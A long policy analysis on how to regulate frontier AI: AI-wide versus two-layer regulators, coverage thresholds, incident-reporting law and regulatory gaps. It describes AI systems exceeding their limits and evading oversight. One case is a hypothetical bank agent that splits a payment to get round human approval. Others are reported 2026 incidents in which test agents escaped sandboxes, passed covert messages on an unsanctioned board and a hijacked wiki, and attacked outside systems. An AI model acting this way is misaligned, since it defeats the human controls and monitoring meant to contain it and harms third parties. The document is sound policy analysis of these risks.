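Ministers could back these duties with offences and fines if both Houses approved. The audit clause could apply to internal deployment because it covers any business that develops AI, whether or not it sells anything. But the bill gives the Authority no power to approve a model, recall it or halt its training, so if an auditor reported a dangerous system, the Authority could not stop it. The bill also does not explain how the Authority would make an unwilling regulator cooperate, and it allows ministers to dissolve the Authority after a consultation.

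Despite its name, the AI Authority would mostly be a coordinating body. Holmes told the Lords that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator", according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024). The bill reached its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024, shortly before a general election ended the session. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, but Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* lists no later stage in that session.

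Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a stronger British body, a National AI Centre with "strong regulatory authority" under statute. The centre would convene the sector regulators, as Holmes's Authority would, but also fill the gaps between them. To do that, it would need the power to give orders to companies that no other regulator supervises.

Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, proposed much more direct control in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), a law review article. He argued that courts would struggle to prevent harm from algorithms whose behaviour even their makers could not fully predict or explain. He wanted a specialist federal agency, modelled on the US medicines regulator, to review the most dangerous algorithms before sale. The agency would classify algorithms by design, complexity and potential for harm. It could then order a company to disclose information about a product,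 restrict how people used it, or keep it off the market until trials had shown that it was safe and effective.

Tutt's illustrative scale of complexity runs from programs that follow fixed instructions to software that can repeatedly improve itself, so he had at least considered systems that raise concern about loss of control. But the strongest power he proposes, to require approval, applies when a product enters the market. A developer that kept a self-improving system for its own research would not need approval unless Congress extended the requirement to internal use.

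Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, prefers enforceable codes of conduct. In 2020 he and two co-authors proposed a new agency for the largest digital platforms, and in *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023) he applied similar ideas to AI. The agency would identify a risk and bring companies and other interested groups together to draft a code, which it would approve and enforce. It could order companies to follow the code and penalise breaches, but companies would not normally need permission for each product. A code could require a developer to secure its models during training or to report when a model escapes from a test. How well this worked would depend largely on how much companies shaped the code, and on whether Congress let the agency impose one when the drafters could not agree.

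### Common rules and sector knowledge

The main objection to an AI-wide regulator is that no single body can know medicine, credit and policing equally well. In 2020, most contributors to a review by the Committee on Standards in Public Life similarly thought a single AI regulator impractical, Legal Futures reported.

Besides staffing, another difficulty is that the same error rate can have different consequences in different fields. Suppose an image-recognition system gives a false alarm for one person in 50. In a cancer clinic, where a doctor checks each alarm with a second scan, that might be better than the existing method. A police camera that scanned 10,000 passers-by would flag 200 innocent people. A single limit for both uses would be too strict for the clinic or too lax for the police.

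Supporters usually reply that the central body would set common rules and sector regulators would apply them. The central body might require every developer to test its systems, keep records and report serious incidents. The medicines regulator would then decide how many false alarms a clinic could accept, and whoever oversaw the police would decide the same for cameras. Holmes's bill broadly follows this division, and the National AI Centre would work alongside sector regulators too.

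This answers the objection but gives up much of the benefit of a single regulator. The complaints office would become partly a referral service, because the medicines regulator would still decide a complaint about the clinic. Rules would stay consistent only if the central body could bind the sector regulators. Otherwise, "adequate testing" could mean something different in each field. The shared pool of technical experts would remain, but a government could create that without a new regulator.

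The central body remains a single point of responsibility only if it can step in and give the order when a sector regulator does nothing. Parliament can then hold it answerable for the result, though the central body will need enough knowledge of medicine or policing to overrule the specialists. If it can only advise, it is a coordinating body, and responsibility stays divided.

The compromise has the fewest drawbacks for general-purpose models, where there is often no sector regulator to defer to. Deciding whether a model can escape from a test environment requires knowledge of AI and computer security, and expertise in credit or medicine adds little. An AI-wide regulator that left everyday uses to other regulators would still have this work to do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on general-purpose models in its November 2026 report.

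## The case for a regulator of frontier developers beside sector regulators

A government could also create a regulator for general-purpose models alone. In this two-layer design, a frontier regulator supervises how the leading developers train, test, use and release their models, while sector regulators continue to supervise what banks, hospitals and employers do with them. The frontier regulator would have few companies to supervise. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the number in the United States at five to ten. The EU's AI Office already does a version of this job, and members of Congress have proposed US bodies to do it.

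### The proposals of 2023

The idea gained wide public attention on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that licensed AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) argued that sector rules are valuable but likely to miss some of the most severe risks. Some of its 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which the proposed rules would have affected. The argument rests partly on the fact that nobody can fully predict what a new model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly with more compute and data, but a particular skill can improve suddenly. Users also find abilities that the developer missed, and customers add more when they retrain a model on their own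 data or connect it to other software. If a government watches only a few safety-critical sectors, a dangerous ability may appear outside them.

Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites. Once the weights are public, criminals and hostile governments can use a copy without dealing with any company that a regulator supervises. The best time to act is therefore while the developer still has the only copy, which is usually before any bank or hospital has seen the model.

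Anderljung and colleagues considered two ways of enforcing safety standards. A supervisory authority could demand information, inspect sites, order audits and fine developers after a breach. Under licensing, a developer would need permission before widely releasing a frontier model, and possibly before training one. Licensing might cover training because thieves can steal an unreleased model, staff use models before the public does, and a company may never intend to release some of them. American law has precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

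The group wanted licensing only for the riskiest work, and warned that it could be too burdensome for the models of 2023. Their worry about unreleased models looks better founded since July 2026, when OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face. But they declined to say whether a new or an existing agency should supervise developers, so their argument supports rules for developers more directly than a new body. The case for a new body also rests on the fact that no existing regulator specialises in training AI models. A financial or medicines regulator that took on the job would have to recruit the same scarce experts as a new body, and would then have two missions with little in common.

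### Ten gaps and five approaches

British ministers accepted the two-layer approach in principle in January 2025. They agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation, promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and said they would keep supporting sector regulators' guidance, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Twenty-two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

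The committee started work on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The same day, it put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* followed on 18 November.

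Most of the report's ten gaps, from the missing limit on acceptable risk to the weak safeguards for irreversible release, arise before a model has a deployer, so sector regulators could do little about them. The committee suggests that closing all ten may require five approaches together, rather than one statute: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would suit a frontier regulator well because it makes the developer work out what could go wrong and leaves the regulator to judge whether it did enough, instead of relying on a list of forbidden practices that goes out of date.

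### Keeping the regulator apart from AISI

AISI is an obvious candidate to regulate frontier developers because it already has the testers, which would save years of recruitment. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning it into an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, but that its voluntary access to them has been under threat.

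The committee's account of AISI, however, supports keeping the institute separate from a regulator. The committee attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants the government to protect both. A developer may show its unsolved problems to a research partner more readily than to a body that can fine it. Separation also keeps the measurement of risks apart from decisions about which ones to accept. AISI can measure how often a model evades its restrictions, but the committee insists that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. A regulator could apply the limits that ministers and Parliament set, using AISI's measurements as evidence.

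This argument is weaker once the law guarantees access, because goodwill then matters less. But a company that hands over only what the law requires may leave out the most useful things its engineers know. Separation is probably worth having if the regulator can also compel access when cooperation fails. Without that power, the regulator would depend on AISI, which would in turn depend on the developers.

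The regulator's strongest powers would be to pause training and to stop a release. Supervisors should be able to "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" a deployment, in Wills's words, quoted in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. A developer can undo a release by switching the model off if customers reach it through the developer's own servers, but not if the developer has published the weights. Developers routinely save checkpoints from which they can resume training, so a pause is less drastic than it sounds. To order one, the regulator would need to know that a run was under way and have some evidence of danger, so the power to stop depends on access and reporting.

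The committee acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. This limits both powers, but a British regulator could keep a model off the UK market much more easily than it could pause a training run in California.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles: human control at every level, transparency with rapid incident reports, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that the principles echoed its report, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. But Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation, and did not include a British frontier regulator among them.

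### Choosing which developers to cover

Industry and governments have mostly agreed that the law should recognise a distinct category of the most advanced systems, according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. They have not agreed on how to define it. A legislature can define the category by training compute, by what a model can do, or by the company that builds it.

Training compute is fairly easy to define and verify, and among models of the same type it correlates strongly with capability, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains. The largest training runs also cost so much that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. A regulator can also anticipate large runs because they require large amounts of scarce chips and energy, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes.

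All this assumes that the most capable models are the ones that took the most compute to train. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, weakened that assumption because it performed better when it had more computing time for each answer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. A compute test can also miss a system of hundreds of small models working together. And as computing becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers models that nobody considers dangerous.

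Counting the operations is becoming harder too. Suppose a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, restarts a failed run from a checkpoint, and uses the finished model to design a more efficient successor. The law would have to specify which of those operations count towards which model. A developer close to the threshold would have an incentive to choose the method that gives the lowest count.

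**Capability.** A legislature could instead name the dangerous abilities, such as deceiving developers or helping someone to make a biological weapon. This targets the risk directly, but the regulator would have to know that a model had such an ability before it had the authority to investigate. Dangerous abilities may well emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Developers would also have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the developer under regulation. Anderljung and colleagues partly avoided this problem by covering models that *could* have dangerous capabilities. They suggested presuming this of any general-purpose model that advances the state of the art, but conceded that their definition was not precise enough for a statute.

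Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate large developers as organisations. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They argue that company spending changes more slowly than the technology, and that legislators without technical training can follow it.

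Supporters of a regulator for frontier developers compare its role to bank supervision. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A large AI developer is more like a bank. A spy might steal the design of a new training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor models, and neither risk comes from the properties of a particular model. A developer could also combine a highly autonomous model with a weaker one that contains dangerous biological data, creating a risk that neither would pose alone.

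The company test also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model, which matters when developers continually update and combine old ones. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between.

The test misses a small company with a dangerous model. It might also miss a large company that divided its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this manageable. Banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and few firms could plausibly claim to be at the frontier, so evasion would be easy to notice.

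A legislature could combine the tests. The law might cover any company that spends above a set amount or has trained at least one model above a compute threshold, and the regulator would supervise all of that company's relevant activities. The law could also cover any developer whose model clearly showed highly dangerous behaviour, though Ball and Ramakrishnan would treat this provision with caution because experts still disagree about what such evidence looks like. The combination would cover more developers than any single test, but it could still miss a cheap model from a small firm until somebody examined it.

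### A bank's agent moves money

Suppose an English bank uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to pay its suppliers. A person must approve any payment above £10,000. The agent has a £45,000 invoice to settle while the approver is away, so it makes five payments of £9,000, which nobody authorised. The bank's instructions were clear, but training had left the model with a tendency to work around controls that stop it from finishing a task.

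The table assumes that each new regulator has all six powers from the committee's list, and that the FCA, the bank's regulator, has no special authority over the bank's technology suppliers.

| Design | Who learns of it | Who investigates | Who can order a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators alone | The bank, then the FCA; the developer if the bank tells it | The FCA examines the bank's controls and records | The FCA can order the bank to restrict the agent; no regulator can order the developer to correct the model |
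| AI-wide regulator | The bank, the FCA and the AI-wide regulator | The AI-wide regulator examines the agent and the model; the FCA examines the bank | The AI-wide regulator can give orders to the bank and the developer; the FCA can still give orders to the bank |
| Two layers | The bank and the FCA, then the frontier regulator and the developer | The FCA examines the bank; the frontier regulator examines the model and the developer | The FCA can give orders to the bank, and the frontier regulator to the developer |

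If there were only sector regulators, the FCA could limit the damage at this bank within hours. The bank might block linked payments, and the agent might then find another way around the limit. A hospital's purchasing agent, built on the same model, might be splitting orders for equipment, and the hospital would report that to someone else. The developer would have a commercial reason to correct the fault and might do so promptly, but it would decide for itself when to act, whom to warn and whether to check the version its own researchers use. That version may be the most worrying, because a model that works around a payment limit might also work around limits on its access to the developer's computers.

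An AI-wide regulator could connect the two cases and deal with the bank, the hospital and the developer itself. But whether the bank's £10,000 limit was reasonable without a check for linked payments is a question about banking, and the FCA and the AI-wide regulator might give the bank different answers.

With two layers, the FCA would still handle that question and specialists would examine the model, but cases would have to pass between them. If the FCA treated the payments as an ordinary failure of controls, the frontier regulator might never hear of them. The FCA should therefore have to refer a case within a fixed period, perhaps three days, when it cannot rule out the model as the cause. It should not have to prove that the model was at fault, since it could not examine the model. When the frontier regulator finds a flaw in the model, it should warn every sector regulator whose companies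 use it.

A shared incident report would make the handover depend less on the FCA's judgement. The bank would send both regulators the same report, giving the model version, the agent's permissions and instructions, and a log of its actions. The developer would report separately on similar complaints from other customers and similar behaviour it had seen in-house.

In September 2026, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements existed for the Hugging Face attack and whether they were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The attack came after agents used an unsanctioned message board to escape their test limits. Sharing reports requires legal permission to pass on confidential information. It also requires limits on who sees that information, because an attacker could use details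 of an uncorrected flaw.

The last requirement is a lead authority for each decision. The FCA could lead on the bank's conduct and customers' money, and the frontier regulator on the model and the developer. Either could issue a temporary order without waiting for the other. The two might disagree, for example if the FCA wanted the model out of every bank but the frontier regulator thought a correction was enough. The law could then let the FCA decide whether banks may use the model, and let the frontier regulator decide whether the developer may supply it to anyone.

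### Disputes over the boundary

Real incidents will seldom have such a clear cause. The bank may have retrained the model on its own payment records, connected it to the payment system and told it that late invoices were unacceptable. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves observe that a system's capabilities and risks increasingly come from the software around the model. The developer would blame the bank's instructions, the bank would blame the model, and each regulator might wait for the other to act.

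Supporters of two layers can reply that regulators do not have to decide who is to blame before they act, and that a court can decide later who pays. The FCA can suspend the agent while the frontier regulator tests the model on a copy of the task, with and without the bank's changes. If the model splits the payments only after the bank's retraining, the bank has most of the work to do. If it splits them in both versions, the developer must correct it, and the bank may still need better controls.

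The boundary between regulators also blurs when a developer enters a regulated field. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using its own model to make money on the financial markets. The FCA would have an interest in the trading and the frontier regulator in the internal deployment. Answering to both would be a burden for the company, but banks already answer to both the FCA and the data protection regulator. The law does have to prevent the two regulators from giving contradictory orders. Defining the frontier regulator's remit by company helps a little, because the regulator need not first prove that a particular model is covered.

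### Small, open-weight and foreign developers

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Chinese developers are releasing more of them, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that they are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. Developers who follow the leaders can also work very cheaply. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to try to recreate ChatGPT. The result was less capable than ChatGPT, but with costs this low, a spending threshold of $1 billion, or even a much lower one, would leave out many developers.

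If the bank's agent had run on a downloaded foreign model, the FCA could still have ordered the bank to stop using it. The frontier regulator could have tested the model and published a warning. But even if the developer had obeyed an order, that would not have changed the copies that the bank and others had already downloaded.

A partial reply is that publishing weights does not in itself exempt a developer. A large company that meets the test would have to satisfy the regulator before release, while the model can still be controlled. Anderljung and colleagues valued open release for research and competition, but thought developers should hold back potentially dangerous frontier models until they could show that release was safe. Security researchers similarly wait to disclose a software flaw until the maker has had time to fix it.

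The reply is weaker for developers behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier regulator would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would pose risks of their own, including deception during training. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They put more weight on protecting critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues put more weight on measures such as having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. Sector regulators would do much of this work. The committee is looking to an international agreement to cover foreign developers. Alongside *Guardrails for growth*, it published a call for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure one.

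## Does any existing regulator's remit reach loss of control?

The case for a frontier regulator depends on existing bodies being unable to deal with the risks it would cover. For loss of control, what they can do depends on the country and on whether the model is being used outside the company that developed it. No UK regulator can act on the risk until a bank, hospital or other regulated organisation uses the model. In the United States, California collects some information before then but has no power to stop a model. The EU's AI Office can also act before then and has stronger powers, though it is unclear whether those powers cover a model that a developer keeps for itself.

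### One model, four stages

Suppose a developer trains a model that tends to continue a task after being told to stop, and to hide that it is doing so. An engineer sees a hint of this during training, when some computers are busier than they should be according to the logs, but nobody finds the cause. The developer gives the model to its own researchers and later sells access to it. Within a year, banks, hospitals and electricity companies are using agents built on the model.

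For each stage, this section identifies which public body could use any of the six powers, from setting a limit on acceptable risk to stopping training or release.

A UK regulator has very little basis for intervening while a model is in training. The data protection regulator could ask whether the training data included personal records, but not whether the model stops when told to. AISI could test an early version if the developer offered one. CAISI is in much the same position in the United States, which Mission Local notes still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

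California has gone further with Senate Bill 53, which requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The engineer's finding might qualify, because reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a few busy computers would be weak evidence of that.

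The AI Office has a better claim to act while a model is still being developed. The European Commission interprets the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models as starting at that stage if the developer intends to sell the model in the EU.

Once the developer's researchers are using the model, California has one more source of information. The web page of Cal OES's cyber unit, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, describes a confidential channel for summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Few laws create a duty this early. But the developer makes the assessment itself, and Cal OES has no right to examine the model to check that assessment. In the EU, the AI Office's position depends on whether the Act covers internal uses, which is unsettled.

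Once a model is released, it clearly falls within the AI Office's remit. Neither the UK nor the United States has a body that can block a release because the developer may be unable to control the model. A consumer regulator could act if the developer advertised an off switch that did not work, but only over the misleading advertisement.

By the last stage, many regulators can act. The FCA can order a bank to switch its agents off, and the regulators of hospitals and electricity networks can restrict the organisations they supervise. In the EU, draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains that national authorities handle serious incidents in high-risk systems under Article 73 of the AI Act, while Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The same fault could therefore be reported to a national authority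 as a problem with a hospital's agent and to the AI Office as a problem with the underlying model.

| Stage | UK | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | AISI, if the developer agrees; no regulator has any of the six powers | AI Office, if the developer intends to sell the model in the EU: access, verification and reports | Cal OES: reports of incidents above a high threshold; CAISI, if the developer agrees |
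| Internal deployment | As in training | AI Office, if the Act covers internal use | Cal OES: the same reports, plus summaries of the developer's own risk assessments |
| Release | No regulator can block release on this ground | AI Office: access, verification, reports, and removal from the EU market | No body can block release on this ground; Cal OES receives the same reports |
| Spread through sectors | Sector regulators can restrict use by the organisations they supervise | AI Office for the model; national authorities for high-risk uses | Sector regulators can restrict use by the organisations they supervise |

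None of these bodies sets a limit on acceptable risk for the model itself. Even the EU's Code of Practice leaves developers to propose their own criteria. Sector regulators' strongest powers also begin only at the last stage, when thousands of organisations may depend on the model and withdrawing it would be most disruptive.

### Who had to be told in 2026

Real incidents soon tested these rules. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could attack software. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, the first in late May. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*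 recounts that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

An authority with a right to early reports might have had several weeks to ask questions, but California's had no such right. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told state legislators on 10 August that the incident had not met the threshold in SB 53 and that the state was relying on voluntary public disclosure, according to a CalMatters transcript. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it chose what to tell them.

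The reason lies in how the law defines a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the definition, which New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused nothing of the kind. The fourth category has three conditions:

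1. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents may have done so, but deception is hard to define for software that was using every available means to finish a task.
2. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment, so this condition is arguably met.
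3. The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to satisfy, since there was no injury and little financial loss.

KQED reads the law as excluding all such safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena follow the wording more closely, but under either reading a developer has a reasonable argument for not reporting. The third condition is also circular in practice. A company may need a thorough investigation to find out whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk, yet a main purpose of reporting is to let the authorities start one.

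A report would not have told the state much anyway. Under the statute, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research learned far more, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period and that they agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation of the hack, which may reveal some of what remains unknown.

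In the EU, the duty to report incidents existed before the power to enforce it. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to pass messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met that standard. The AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines only on 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported, so in the spring it could have received a report but not compelled answers.

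The British incident is odder because AISI was running the agents. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise of 122 runs on seven models with internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, told GitHub and other affected parties, and planned an outside review with METR.

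AISI's account of the incident mentions no regulator that it had to notify. A new British regulator with authority only over developers would not have imposed that duty on AISI. To cover a similar incident, its remit would have to extend to organisations that test frontier models, including government bodies.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their systems had gained access to outside organisations' systems, and Anthropic's witness at the California hearing said that one of the models involved in its incident was not a frontier model. A remit defined strictly by training compute could miss such a model, even at a company the regulator already supervised. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company test would include it, because the test covers everything a large developer trains or uses.

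The companies themselves decided to stop. OpenAI paused some internal work on a forthcoming model, Astra, after concluding that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously, Fortune (2026) reported. In September it disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026). Days later it paused training for a second time because agents had escaped again, despite security improvements made after the Hugging Face attack, Kahn (2026) reported. These pauses may well have been sensible, but the company that decided to pause, and bore the cost, would also decide when it was safe to start again.

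### How a shared risk ends up with no owner

Scholars of administrative law have studied divided responsibility for decades, mostly with older problems in mind. Jurisdiction is overlapping when two agencies can both act on the same matter, and underlapping when no agency can act on it, which is a gap in the sense used here. Jacob Gersen, an American law professor, used both terms in the title of a 2006 article.

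Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, discuss fragmentation, a related pattern in which each agency has authority over part of a larger problem. They quote President Obama's complaint that the Interior Department was in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. Such divisions can produce duplication and gaps, but they think the main difficulty is coordination.

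Freeman and Rossi would rather have agencies consult one another, sign formal agreements and make rules jointly than merge. They do not expect mergers to solve the problems of divided authority, because legislatures divide it for reasons that persist and a merger could waste the knowledge of specialised agencies. They argue that coordination can reduce costs for government and companies while preserving a useful degree of competition between agencies. Biber (2012), responding to their article, agrees that there will always be a question of how far to combine or split decisions.

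This is a good argument against merging the regulators of banks and hospitals, but it applies less well to an unreleased model. One of two departments is in charge of salmon at every stage of their lives, so the two can share what they know and agree on a plan. Coordination lets agencies combine the powers they already have. If none of ten regulators has the power to inspect a developer's research computers, a formal agreement among them will not give them that power.

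Overlap is a different remedy from coordination. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) argues that when Congress reformed bank supervision, it strengthened coordination but failed to consider more overlap, which might have stopped banks from choosing the weakest regulator. A legislature could apply the same idea to AI by giving two bodies authority over the same developer, so that the second could act if the first did not. It would have to create that authority, because often no existing body has it.

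Regulators may also leave a gap that they could try to fill. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, finds mixed evidence for lawyers' common assumption that agencies want to expand. An agency may prefer to keep firm control of its existing work and avoid a field that is controversial or would bring it into conflict with other agencies. Gersen calls this under-reaching and gives two examples. The US Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases, and the FDA maintained for many years that it could not regulate tobacco. Frontier AI is controversial, hard to understand and close to other agencies' work, so a cautious regulator has good reason to read its remit narrowly.

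Costs and benefits give it another reason. Suppose that losing control of one widely used model would cost £5 billion, spread evenly over ten sectors, and that there is a 1% chance of this in any year. The expected loss is £50 million a year. Suppose also that a precaution, such as continuous outside testing of the model, would remove the risk for £20 million a year. The precaution is worth having, because it prevents £30 million a year more in expected losses than it costs.

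Suppose instead that the decision falls to ten sector regulators, each of which must justify the costs it imposes by the benefits to its own sector. Each sector's share of the expected loss is £5 million, and the precaution costs £20 million, so all ten regulators would correctly conclude that they could not justify ordering it. Sector regulators will reject a precaution that is worthwhile overall whenever *pL*/*n* < *C* < *pL*, where *p* is the chance of the loss, *L* is its size, *n* is the number of sectors and *C* is the cost of the precaution.

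An uneven loss would be easier to deal with. If half of it fell on banking, the financial regulator would weigh a £25 million loss against the £20 million cost of the precaution and order it on its own, to everyone's benefit. If the loss were spread evenly, coordination would also work, because ten regulators sharing the cost equally would each weigh a £2 million cost against a £5 million loss.

But suppose that only 30% of the loss falls on the ten sectors and the rest falls on people and businesses that none of the regulators covers. Together the ten regulators would count £15 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so they would turn it down even if they cooperated perfectly. Only a body that counted the whole loss would order it. Nobody knows the probability of losing control of a model, but whatever it is, a regulator that counts only part of the loss will undervalue the precaution.

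### The same pattern in twenty jurisdictions

The gap is common outside the UK and California too. For their August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen countries that have no frontier developer of their own, including the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers searched official legal databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, and recorded individual provisions instead of just counting laws. They looked for four things:

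- duties to assess large-scale risks;
- ways of evaluating models or verifying claims about them;
- prohibitions, with any monitoring for breaches;
- duties to report serious incidents.

When a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. They also treated any provision on loss of control as relevant, even in a general AI law, because they regard the risk as inherent to advanced general-purpose models.

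Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas. Eleven had provisions in all four, but just five of those had more than one in each. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

Prohibitions on what people do with AI were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system is able to do. This matters for loss of control because a regulator can enforce a ban on using AI for fraud after somebody commits fraud, but it would have to test models first to enforce a ban on those that evade human control.

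Schwab and colleagues attribute the concentration of duties on users of AI to regulators' existing relationships. Incident reports, for example, go through channels set up under older rules. A financial regulator can easily add a question about AI to a form that every bank already fills in, but it has no such form for a developer that is not a financial firm.

The study has limits. Countries without a frontier developer may have seen little point in writing rules for training, and the researchers left out defence and national security law, which might give governments other powers. They also used AI models to extract much of the data. But rules in places that do have frontier developers also have gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the California and EU rules which found that neither required developers to report near misses or had a way to add up related incidents that were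 each too small to report. The early signs at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face were near misses of this kind.

### What sector regulators could still do

Defenders of sector regulators can fairly argue that existing remits reach some cases of loss of control, because the harm has to fall on somebody and much of the economy already has a regulator. If an AI agent disrupts a hospital and will not stop, the health regulator can treat it as unsafe equipment without needing a theory of loss of control. The regulator will also know better than an AI specialist which wards can manage without the system.

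This covers the visible damage in regulated organisations, but no sector regulator supervised Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, in the way a bank or hospital is supervised. Hugging Face went to the police. Criminal law was also an awkward fit because, as Snow told the California legislators, no human had directed the intrusions.

Acting after the harm also depends on people being able to regain control without unacceptable losses, which they cannot do in the severe cases that Bengio and colleagues describe. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm than the attack on Hugging Face did.

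Sector regulators, however, can act before harm occurs by limiting what any AI system may do. An energy regulator could require a person to confirm every command that disconnects customers. A telecoms regulator could make operators keep a way of running their networks without AI, and a financial regulator could cap the value of payments that agents may make in an hour. These limits have a large advantage over rules for developers because they apply to every model, including those that are foreign, stolen, open-weight or too small to count as frontier models, so a frontier regulator could not replace them.

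In the UK, if the Treasury designates a supplier as critical to the financial system, the Bank of England and the FCA can give it directions and make rules for the services it provides to financial firms. A large AI developer could become such a supplier. But the power exists to protect financial stability, so it would be a poor basis for inspecting a research project unrelated to finance.

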